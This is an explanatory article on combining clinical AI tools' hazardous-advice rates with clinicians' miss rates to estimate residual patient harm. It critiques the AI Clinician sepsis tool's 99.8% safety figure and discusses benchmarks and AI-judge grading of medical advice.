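# Combining AI error rates and clinicians' miss rates into an estimate of residual harm

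## What the calculation combines and where independence enters

A decision-support tool is software that advises a clinician about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some of the advice is hazardous, meaning that following it would endanger the patient. Clinicians reject some of this hazardous advice and accept the rest. Safety analysts estimate how much is accepted by multiplying the rate at which the tool gives hazardous advice by the rate at which clinicians fail to reject it. The product is the residual rate, the share of all decisions in which the tool gives hazardous advice and the clinician accepts it. Analysts can then estimate residual harm, the patient harm expected from the hazardous advice that clinicians accept.

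Researchers at Imperial College London built a tool of this kind, the AI Clinician, to recommend treatment for sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), the software reads 48 features of the patient's electronic record and recommends, for each four-hour window, a dose range for intravenous fluids and another for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinician in charge decides whether to follow the recommendation.

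Any estimate of such a tool's safety has to cover the clinician as well as the software. Habli and colleagues argue that nobody can assure the safety of the tool in isolation, because the system under assessment now includes the person using it. They also see a dilemma, because clinicians who work out their own opinion on every case get little from the tool, while those who accept its advice blindly provide no safeguard. Most clinicians will fall somewhere in between, and their position can't be inferred from the tool's accuracy.

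Counting injuries directly would be better, but no one can do it, so analysts build the estimate from its parts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, found no estimate of AI-related harm in the literature with a proper denominator. Reports of incidents with medical devices show that injuries happen, but not how often people used the devices safely.

### The path from a risky situation to harm

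An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later step according to what succeeds or fails. Engineers use event trees to trace accidents in nuclear plants. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Event tree*, each sequence ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

For a decision-support tool the tree starts with a decision about a patient. It splits first on whether the situation is risky, that is, whether some advice the tool could give would be hazardous. In a risky situation the tool then gives either hazardous or safe advice, and the clinician accepts or rejects it. A last split separates the patients who come to harm from those who do not, since a patient may tolerate a wrong dose or a colleague may correct it in time. The residual rate stops one step short of that last split:

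**residual rate = share of decisions that are risky × chance of hazardous advice in a risky situation × miss rate**

The miss rate is the share of hazardous advice that the clinician accepts. Multiplying the first two factors gives the hazardous-advice rate, which is the share of all decisions in which the tool gives hazardous advice. Some studies measure this rate directly rather than measuring the two factors separately.

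In an invented example, 10% of 10,000 decisions are risky. The tool gives hazardous advice in 5% of the risky situations, and clinicians accept 20% of that advice.

```
10,000 decisions
├── not risky (90%): 9,000
└── risky (10%): 1,000
    ├── safe advice (95%): 950
    └── hazardous advice (5%): 50
        ├── clinician rejects it (80%): 40
        └── clinician accepts it (20%): 10  → possible harm
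```

Ten decisions in 10,000 end on the bottom branch, a residual rate of 0.1%. The other 99.9% of patients did not necessarily get safe treatment. A clinician who rejects hazardous advice may still fail to find the right treatment. Clinicians also reject some safe advice (the false-rejection rate is the share of safe advice they reject), and what they do instead can be worse.

Real data for the first split exist for the sepsis tool. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses intensive-care records containing 984,269 data points. Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, was below 55 mm Hg at 29,089 of them (about 3%), where the danger is leaving the low pressure untreated. It was above 95 mm Hg at 118,869 points (about 12%), where the danger is giving a maximum dose of vasopressor.

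These shares depend on the thresholds the analyst chooses. Clinicians have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the tool with human clinicians over a range of thresholds. A looser threshold counts more situations as risky and usually lowers the chance of hazardous advice in each, but the product remains valid as long as both factors use the same definition. One of their four hazardous scenarios is a subset of another, so a total across scenarios must count the shared patients only once.

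### When the product is exact

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. For events A and B the definition is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where the upright bar means "given". Write R for a risky situation, H for hazardous advice and A for acceptance. The formula becomes

P(R) × P(H | R) × P(A | R and H) = P(R and H and A)

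and with the numbers above it reads 1,000/10,000 × 50/1,000 × 10/50 = 10/10,000. Every denominator cancels against the numerator before it. The equation holds however strongly the failures of tool and clinician are linked, because it assumes nothing about the link. It requires only that each factor be conditional on all the steps before it, so that the miss rate comes from the tool's own hazardous advice, in the situations where the tool gives it, with the clinicians who receive it.

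*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kenya, met that requirement. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 patient encounters at 16 primary care clinics where clinicians could consult a tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted the recommendations in 67 of those encounters, a miss rate of 58%. Multiplying the two rates gives 67 of 1,469, or 4.6%, because the 115 cancels. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcome for any patient as a result.

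The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs depend on judgement. A single evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 cases that the panel classed as major safety concerns. A bigger problem for the tree is that acceptance was a matter of degree. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 encounters and partly in 42. Counting only full adoption gives a miss rate of 22% and a residual rate of 1.7%, well under half the residual rate when partial adoption is included.

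Partial adoption may be normal. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made far better decisions than they would have by always following it. The paper calls this kind of indirect influence "advice adaptation." A branch with two limbs cannot represent a physician who halves a recommended dose. A third limb is easy to add, but it needs its own estimate of the chance of harm.

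### Where independence enters

A tool that no hospital has used yet has no record like the Kenyan one, so its assessors have to borrow a miss rate from elsewhere. That rate comes from clinicians facing other cases, other advice or both, and sometimes from different clinicians. Using it assumes that clinicians would miss the tool's real errors just as often. This is an assumption of independence, which means that the chance of one failure is the same whether or not the other occurs. The assumption is easy to overlook because the formula looks the same as before.

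Suppose the 20% in the invented example came from an experiment in which researchers planted wrong advice in ordinary cases, but the tool's real errors fall mostly on obscure cases, where clinicians would accept 60% of them. Then 30 pieces of hazardous advice get through instead of 10, and the residual rate is 0.3%, three times the estimate. This is positive dependence, which means the failures coincide more often than their separate rates imply. The estimate can also be too high. If the tool's real errors are cruder than the planted ones and clinicians accept only 4% of them, two pieces of hazardous advice get through.

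The rate at which clinicians follow advice in general is easy to record, but it can stand in for a miss rate only if they follow unsafe advice as often as the rest. The trial report *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), also from Kenya, includes both an error rate and a general acceptance rate. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied red alerts, which the software raised when it classified something in the clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. They rated 42 of the outputs (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 encounters and partly in 573, or 76.8% in all. Multiplying 4.2% by 76.8% gives 3.2%, but the 76.8% covers responses to all 1,000 outputs, 918 of which the experts thought definitely or mostly safe. In the earlier Kenyan study, clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice more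 often than beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues put uptake at 58% for harmful recommendations and 22% for beneficial ones.

Borrowing a miss rate from another setting carries a similar risk. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. To keep trials of such software short, the proportion of cancers is set far above the less than 1% found in a screened population, and this may change how readers perform. With experience, readers may also grow complacent about the software's marks or become better at spotting its failures, and either would make an old miss rate wrong.

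### Review of advice and parallel reading

"Both fail" means different things in review of advice and in parallel reading. In review of advice, the arrangement discussed so far, the clinician sees the tool's advice and accepts or rejects it. In parallel reading, the tool and clinician judge the same case separately before anyone compares their answers.

In parallel reading, the tool and the clinician judge each case separately, and the double-fault rate is the share of cases in which both are wrong. Their individual error rates can be measured separately, but multiplying them gives the double-fault rate only if the errors are independent. If the tool errs on 5% of cases and the clinician on 10%, the product is 0.5%. The true rate could be anything from zero, if they never err on the same case, to 5%, if the clinician errs wherever the tool does. The two can also both be wrong and still disagree.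 For example, the tool may recommend too much fluid when the clinician would give too little, and comparing their answers would at least expose the conflict.

When a clinician reviews the tool's advice, "both fail" means that the tool gives hazardous advice and the clinician accepts it. The clinician's unaided error rate is not in that formula. A clinician who would have chosen correctly alone may still accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice instead of doing one's own checking), and one who would have erred alone may recognise that the recommendation is dangerous. Using the unaided error rate as the miss rate therefore assumes both that the failures are independent and that seeing the advice does not change the clinician's judgement.

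Which arrangement a hospital has can be hard to tell from its instructions. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers told to examine the films alone first may in fact take in the software's marks at the same time, perhaps without noticing. They therefore prefer a formula that makes no assumption about how the software affects the reader:

P(clinician fails) = P(clinician fails | tool fails) × P(tool fails) + P(clinician fails | tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds)

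For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a patient for more tests, the first term is the residual rate. The second term covers cases where the tool was right but the clinician still went wrong, and it can be larger than the first. In 362 of the Kenyan encounters, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool, compared with 67 in which they followed harmful advice.

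### Wrong actions and missing ones

Hazardous advice can be an error of commission, which recommends a wrong action, or an error of omission, which leaves out a necessary one. Festor and colleagues defined sepsis scenarios of both kinds. Giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high is an error of commission, as is giving more fluid to a patient with normal pressure who has already accumulated over ten litres. Giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient whose pressure is dangerously low is an error of omission.

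The tree treats wrong and missing advice alike, but a clinician can see a wrong dose on the screen and object to it, whereas they "accept" a missing one by doing nothing. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. The Kenyan tool produced a related problem. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, the clinician's own judgement has failed before the review begins, and the tool's advice offers no reason to reconsider.

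A miss rate for one form may therefore be badly wrong for the other, and an average over both depends on the mix. If the 50 pieces of hazardous advice in the invented example consist of 40 wrong actions, of which clinicians accept 10%, and 10 omissions, of which they accept 60%, then ten get through, as before. If a software update changes the mix to 20 wrong actions and 30 omissions, 20 get through. The residual rate doubles even though the hazardous-advice rate and the clinicians' acceptance rate for each form are unchanged.

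## A worked case: the 99.8% figure for a sepsis dosing tool

The AI Clinician's developers made this calculation for their own tool in 2022. They estimated that patients would get safe treatment in 99.8% of cases, a figure that appears in the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician demonstrator project report* (2022). The calculation uses the three factors of the residual-rate formula:

**16% of decisions risky × 12% hazardous advice × 8% missed = 0.15%**

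Subtracting 0.15% from 100% leaves 99.85%, which the report gives as 99.8%. Each "case" is a decision rather than a patient. A patient who spends several days in intensive care goes through many decisions, so a patient's chance of receiving at least one hazardous treatment is higher than 0.15%.

### The two barriers

The York report sets out the calculation as a hazard diagram, which traces the route from a risky situation to a dangerous treatment and marks the safeguards, or barriers, along it. The prevention barrier is the tool giving safe advice, and the recovery barrier is the clinician stopping any hazardous advice the tool gives. A barrier's integrity is the chance that it works.

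```
risky situation: 16% of decisions
      │
PREVENTION BARRIER: the tool gives safe advice
      │             (holds 88%, fails 12%)
      │
hazardous advice: 1.9% of decisions
      │
RECOVERY BARRIER: the clinician stops the advice
      │           (holds 92%, fails 8%)
      │
hazardous treatment: 0.15% of decisions
```

Most of the 99.8% comes from the 84% of decisions that the calculation counts as safe because they fall outside the four hazardous scenarios the developers defined. Safe advice in those scenarios brings the total to 98.1%, and the clinicians' review adds the last 1.8 percentage points.

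Nobody checked the advice in that 84%. In their 2022 safety study, Festor and colleagues acknowledge many other hazards, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The published study has four scenarios, while the project's web page, the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five. The 99.8% is therefore the share of decisions free of four particular errors, and adding scenarios could raise but not lower the share of risky decisions and the count of hazardous advice.

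### The figure's place in AMLAS

The developers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting.

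Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Define the scope within which the model has to be safe.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the model.
3. Check the data.
4. Check the training.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. Test whether the system's safety requirements still hold once the model is part of it.

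The 2022 safety study covers part of this sequence. The safety requirements came from the four scenarios, and the developers then retrained the model and checked it against those requirements. They left out data management and field testing.

The miss rate fits best in the last stage, deployment, because it describes the clinicians who work with the model. The fit is awkward, though, since no model was running in the experiment that produced the rate. The York report treats that experiment as verification, while *Rewards and reprimands*, a University of York blog post by the team, places it under deployment. NHS guidance on applying the method, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), asks manufacturers to consider safety requirements for automation bias and for how people and machines work together, and the recovery barrier depends on both.

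AMLAS also doesn't fully match the tool, because it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions lead to rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) later adapted AMLAS to such models, partly to deal with feedback, where a model's actions affect the situations in which it is used next. That feedback affects the 16%, which comes from patients whom clinicians treated without the tool. If clinicians start following the tool's advice, their patients' blood pressures will change, and so will the share of decisions that are risky.

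### Where the 16% and the first 12% come from

Readers can recalculate both figures from the 2022 safety study, which used MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care records. For each of the four scenarios, the table gives the number of data points at which the danger was present and the number at which clinicians made the hazardous choice. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

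| Scenario | Hazardous choice | Risky data points | Clinicians' hazardous choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B. High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

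The risky data points add up to 158,028, or 16% of the 984,269 in the dataset.

The 12% comes from the retrained model. The original model learned from a single reward, based on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched one of the four scenarios. They had found by trial and error that this was enough to change the model's behaviour. The retrained model still recommended a hazardous choice at 18,929 of 158,028 data points, or 12%. The original did so at 20,079, so the penalty removed only about 6% of the hazardous recommendations.

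The total of 158,028 counts some data points twice, because C lies within A and some of the patients in D may also be in B. If all the patients in D were also in B, the risky share would fall to 15%. The product would still be 18,929 out of 984,269, a hazardous-advice rate of 1.9%, because the total cancels.

A more serious weakness is that the 18,929 comes from the training dataset. The developers penalised the model for four specific errors during training, then counted those errors in the same data. Under AMLAS, developers should verify a model on unseen inputs because it may do worse on new patients. The study gives no rate for such patients, so the 1.9% could well be too low.

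### The other 12%

The safety study contains a second figure of 12%, which is easy to confuse with the first. By the paper's count, clinicians made hazardous choices at 21,489 data points and the retrained model recommended them at 18,929, a relative reduction of 12%. An analyst cannot use this figure as an error rate, because it depends on how well the clinicians did. A tool that gave hazardous advice in half of all risky situations would show the same reduction if clinicians made hazardous choices in 57% of them.

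The project's slides seem to mix the two up. They give the prevention barrier an integrity of 0.881. Integrity should be the share of risky data points at which the tool gave no hazardous advice:

1 − 18,929 / 158,028 = 0.880

The ratio of the tool's hazardous choices to the clinicians' is slightly different:

18,929 / 21,489 = 0.881

So the slides' number matches the comparison with clinicians. The evidence is weak because it depends on one digit in the third decimal place, and a count of risky data points only a few hundred higher would also have given 0.881.

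If it was a mistake, it had no material effect here, because the two numbers are almost equal. They are further apart for the original model, whose ratio to the clinicians' total is 0.934 while its integrity is 0.873. Using the ratio there would give a barrier failure rate of 6.6% instead of 12.7%, roughly halving the estimated residual rate.

The clinicians' total is doubtful. The four rows in the paper add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated 21,489. Such a round difference looks like a typing error, though overlap between scenarios could also explain a lower total. Using 22,489 would make the relative reduction 16%, but it wouldn't change the 99.8% figure, because a correct calculation of that figure doesn't use the clinicians' total.

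### The simulation behind the miss rate

The 8% comes from an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in full. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin the doctor could examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a member of the research team played the bedside nurse.

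The doctor first assessed the patient, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline (a vasopressor) for the next hour, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. A screen then showed a recommendation. The doctor rated their agreement with it, prescribed again and could again ask for help. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to be given automatically.

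This made 228 trials, of which 76 had hazardous advice and 152 had safe advice. The first trial always had safe advice, to build some trust in the tool. The researchers wrote every recommendation themselves, but the doctors believed the advice came from an AI tool that had performed well on past data and had not yet been tested prospectively.

Doctors stopped 83% of the hazardous advice and 29% of the safe advice. The University of York report gives 81.6% instead of 83%, a difference of one trial (62 of 76 is 81.6%, and 63 of 76 is 82.9%). The lower figure fits the paper's own breakdown better. Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the hazardous advice and senior doctors stopped 83%, so the average across these two similar-sized groups can't be 83%.

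To get a miss rate of 8%, the researchers also counted a trial as a success if the doctor let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion. This raised the success rate to 92%, or 70 of 76 trials, and left six misses. Because the rate is based on only six misses, the confidence limits on the final figure are wide.

### Requests for senior advice

Festor and colleagues reason that a senior opinion would most likely lead to hazardous advice being rejected. That is plausible, but the 8% figure holds only if this happens every time, and the senior doctors in the experiment let through 17% of the hazardous advice they saw.

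A request for help also doesn't show that the doctor had noticed a problem. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, in 57% after hazardous advice, and in 36% after safe advice. Hazardous advice prompted more requests, but many of the doctors who asked would probably have asked whatever the screen showed. On a real ward, a senior colleague also has to be available to help. The researchers suggest that junior doctors may need access to senior advice before they use some of these tools.

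The nurse's part in the experiment shows that colleagues can also make things worse. In one of each doctor's two hazardous trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes the scripts. If the doctor wanted to stop the advice, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the staff had, that new technology was pointless if nobody used it, and that the family might ask why the staff had gone against it. If the doctor had let the advice through, the nurse argued for stopping it.

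In 36 of the 38 trials, the doctor's decision stayed the same. In the other two, junior doctors who had decided to stop the hazardous advice then let it through. No doctor switched from letting the advice through to stopping it, so the nurse's warnings did not protect any patients.

The table shows the residual rate recalculated under different assumptions about these trials, with the hazardous-advice rate held at 1.9%. The second row assumes that a consulted senior doctor would stop 83% of the hazardous advice, as the seniors in the experiment did.

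| What counts as a miss | Misses in 76 trials | Miss rate | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopped, and no request for senior advice | 6 | 8% | 0.15% |
| As above, plus the advice a consulted senior would let through | about 7 | 10% | 0.19% |
| Not stopped by the doctor (83% stopped) | 13 | 17% | 0.33% |
| Not stopped by the doctor (81.6% stopped) | 14 | 18% | 0.35% |
| As above, plus the two doctors whom the nurse persuaded | 16 | 21% | 0.40% |

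Without the assumption about senior advice, the residual rate of hazardous treatment is more than twice the published one. The change looks trivial when expressed as the rate of safe treatment, which falls from 99.8% of cases to about 99.7%.

### Whether stopping the advice makes treatment safe

The experiment measured whether doctors would stop an automatic treatment, but in practice they would have to prescribe it themselves. The researchers framed the question this way because a doctor may disagree with a recommendation without thinking it dangerous. Some doctors who would have let the treatment continue might therefore have prescribed something safer, which would make the true miss rate lower than 17 or 18%.

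A doctor may also stop the AI's recommendation but still move their own prescription towards it. Across all the trials, doctors changed their prescription 46% of the time after seeing the recommendation. After hazardous advice, the noradrenaline dose they prescribed shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. For one of the simulated patients, the entire safe dose was 0.09. The shifts seem to have been largest among doctors who then asked for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected some of them.

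The 99.8% calculation is meant to count safe treatments, but it omits a large term, the false-rejection rate, which is the 29% of safe advice that doctors stopped. Its effect can be roughly estimated from the records. The tool gave no hazardous advice at about 139,000 of the risky data points. If clinicians rejected 29% of that advice and then made hazardous choices as often as they do in the records (14% of risky data points), about 5,700 hazardous treatments would follow. That is 0.58% of all decisions, nearly four times the published 0.15%. The estimate is probably too high, because good advice is likely to influence even the clinicians who reject it.

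### Whether one miss rate fits all four scenarios

Using the 8% for the tool's own hazardous advice assumes independence, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The hazardous doses in the simulation were deliberately extreme. For a patient with infected, leaking heart valves, the safe recommendation was 0.02 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute and the hazardous one was 0.47, more than twenty times as much. Festor and colleagues say that their definition of a hazardous dose could lead them to overestimate how often doctors stop such advice. Doctors had also committed to their own dose before they saw the recommendation, which makes an extreme recommendation easier to spot.

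Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was hazardous, but not significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong with it. They may simply have reacted to an implausible number, which would not help much against a moderate error. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were hazardous, compared with about one in fifty in the records, and doctors who rarely see errors may be less watchful.

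The patients differed as well. Festor and colleagues list the vital signs and doses for all six in the 2023 version. The mean arterial pressures, calculated from the blood pressures on the monitor, range from 54 to 80 mm Hg. None is near scenario B's threshold of 95, yet that scenario accounts for three-quarters of the risky data points. None of the six hazardous recommendations strictly meets any of the four scenarios' definitions. The closest is for a man with a mean pressure of 54, for whom the "AI" recommended no vasopressor and 40 ml of fluid an hour, but scenario A requires 20 ml or less.

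The hazardous-advice rate and the miss rate therefore describe different errors in different patients. A bedside study could in principle measure both rates in the same decisions. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* is a registered observational study in which the tool is to run in real time in intensive care. It can measure a miss rate only if clinicians see the advice and respond to it.

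The hospital records suggest how much the miss rate might vary. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated at 53.7% of the data points in scenario A, but gave the maximum dose of vasopressor at only 2.5% of those in scenario B. A clinician who would have left low blood pressure untreated anyway has little reason to object when the tool recommends the same. Advice to give the maximum dose to a patient whose pressure is already high would surprise almost any clinician. The miss rate is probably well above 8% in scenario A and may be below 8% in scenario B.

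The overall rate then depends on how the tool's errors divide between the scenarios. Suppose they divide as the clinicians' own hazardous choices did, with about 70% in scenario A, and clinicians accept each kind of hazardous advice as often as they made the same choice unaided. The miss rate would be 44% and the residual rate 0.85%, more than five times the published figure. This illustrates how much the result can change, but it is not a better estimate, because how often clinicians make an error unaided does not measure how often they miss it in the tool's advice.

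Some of those recorded choices were probably not errors either. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less ill, with less organ failure and no sedation, and they may have decided that these patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude dying patients from whom clinicians had deliberately withheld treatment, but they think some remain in the data. Advice to leave those patients untreated would count as hazardous in the 12% without endangering anyone, and a clinician would be right to accept it.

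## Measuring how often the tool gives hazardous advice

The sepsis tool's developers got their hazardous-advice rate by applying four fixed rules to hospital records. That method suits a tool that recommends doses, but many newer tools answer in free text, so a clinician or another AI model has to read each answer and judge whether following it would endanger the patient. The choice between clinicians and a model can change the measured rate by a factor of two.

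### Fixed rules applied to patient records

A rule takes the patient's recorded condition and the tool's recommendation and returns a yes or no for each decision. Analysts can apply it the same way to a million data points, and anyone with the data can repeat the count. But a rule misses hazards that nobody thought to write down, and it can't account for a good reason that the record leaves out.

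Records can also show the right answer if they cover a long enough period. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of software that reads breast X-rays, covering 447,676 past examinations. In a Norwegian study of 122,969 of these, the software missed 212 cancers. Doctors had found 99 of them at screening, but the other 113 were found only between screening rounds. Without follow-up after screening, the study would have counted fewer than half of the software's misses.

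### Expert grading and the NOHARM benchmark

Experts can grade a tool's free-text advice one answer at a time, or they can list harmful actions beforehand and check each answer against the list. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list. Its benchmark consists of 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. The current version, from July 2026, adds 1,000 variants in which physicians altered details of the cases.

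Each case comes with a list of about 42 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Eight language models suggested the actions, good and bad, and a physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians then independently rated every action on a nine-point scale that combines appropriateness with the severity of harm from taking an inappropriate action or omitting an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it severe, and otherwise it is downgraded to moderate.

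The model under test writes a plan for the patient, and an AI grader checks which of the listed actions the plan contains. The hazard rate is the share of cases with at least one severe error. The grader's agreement with physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.804. The grader was strict about omissions, which may raise the rate. The unanimity rule lowers it, and so does the list, because a dangerous recommendation that isn't on the list goes uncounted.

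Across the main set of 28 recent models, Wu and colleagues report severe errors in up to 22.6% of cases. For the most commonly used models, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, quote a range from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmark's team runs ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where developers can submit newer models for automatic testing.

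More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so an analyst using these results needs the rate at which clinicians miss omissions, not a miss rate from an experiment with planted wrong doses. Models left out fewer necessary actions when they wrote longer answers, so Wu and colleagues penalised length to stop a model from scoring well by listing everything. In an earlier version of the paper, models tuned to recommend little were less safe, although their answers looked more careful.

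Some of the paper's conclusions changed between versions. The earlier version reported that general measures of a model's ability did not reliably predict its safety. The current one finds that they do across the full range of models but hardly at all among the better half, where scores on a typical general benchmark explained only 9% of the variation in severe-error rates. The earlier version also reported that combining different companies' models reduced harm, but the current one finds this only when a strong model produced the final answer. Anyone who quotes a NOHARM figure should therefore say which version it comes from. The current version also includes a randomised study of physicians and a comparison with doing nothing, which bear on whether patients are better off with the tool.

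### Grading errors in medical summaries

Clinicians act on what a consultation summary records, even though it isn't advice. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

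A hallucination was a statement in the note that the transcript did not support, and an omission was a clinically relevant statement missing from the note. Either was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

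Across the 450 notes, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. An individual hallucination was more likely than an individual omission to be major (44% against 17%) and so, as Asgari and colleagues stress, more likely to lead to harm.

Major errors then got a second grade for the worst harm they might cause, on a five-step scale adapted from medical device certification. The steps are minor (a slight injury with quick recovery), significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. They take account of how many people are affected, so one death is major and several are catastrophic. The framework combines this grade with a likelihood band to give a risk score. The bands are too coarse to estimate a residual rate, since "medium" covers anything from 10% to 60%.

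All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the baseline prompts (the instructions given to the model).

### Grading by another AI model

Having doctors read every sentence is slow and expensive. An AI judge can rate every answer the tool produces, using the case and written grading instructions. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, an audit published by Chen, Jiang and colleagues in November 2026, compared such a judge with clinicians.

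Researchers replayed 300 patient cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital. A version of the language model Qwen acted as judge, rating each part of the decision for potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The decision as a whole received the highest of these ratings and was classed as "potentially unsafe" if that was 2 or above. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 1,372 decisions. The middle of their three ratings became the reference standard, and senior physicians settled wide disagreements.

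The judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference standard. The reference standard rating was lower in 71% of the cases where the judge rated the harm as severe.

It would be easy to conclude that the judge is merely too strict and that halving its rate would fix it. Kappa shows otherwise. It was only 0.21 for potentially unsafe decisions, and together with the two totals it determines how far the two sets of decisions overlap. With these totals, chance alone would produce agreement on 50% of decisions, so a kappa of 0.21 means actual agreement on 0.50 + 0.21 × 0.50, or 60.5%. The rest follows by subtraction:

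| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Judge: not unsafe | 6.5% | 43.5% | 50% |
| Total | 23.5% | 76.5% | 100% |

Clinicians agreed with only about a third of the judge's flags. The judge also failed to flag more than a quarter of the decisions that clinicians considered unsafe.

Suppose clinicians using such a system accept 20% of its hazardous advice. The residual rate is 50% × 20% = 10% with the judge's figure and 23.5% × 20% = 4.7% with the reference standard, so using the judge instead of the reference standard more than doubles the estimate.

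The 10% is also wrong on its own terms. If the 20% describes advice that clinicians would call unsafe, it doesn't apply to the 33% of decisions that only the judge flagged. Clinicians would accept far more of those, perhaps 70%, which is about the share of safe advice that doctors let through in the sepsis simulation. Then the share of decisions that the judge flags and clinicians accept is

17% × 20% + 33% × 70% = 26.5%

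Under the judge's definition, the miss rate is 53%, and most of the "misses" are advice that other clinicians would also have accepted. An analyst can use either definition of hazardous advice but has to use the same one for the miss rate.

The reference standard is also uncertain, because raters disagree about which errors are harmful. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors for moderate or severe potential harm, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). The NOHARM study reports 95.5% agreement among physicians, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 95.5% covers single, clearly described actions that were either appropriate or inappropriate, counts ratings within two points of each other as agreeing, and isn't corrected for chance. The pilot used only decisions already suspected of being errors, where agreement is hardest to reach.

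The judge can still save work if clinicians check a random sample of what it passes as well as what it flags. The two checks give a corrected rate:

```
flagged and unsafe:      50% × 34% = 17.0%
not flagged but unsafe:  50% × 13% =  6.5%
corrected rate:                      23.5%
```

Chen and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, sampling whole cases and weighting each according to how likely it was to be chosen. Checking only the flagged decisions would have given 17%.

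### Choosing the denominator

The same errors can produce very different rates, depending on what they are divided by.

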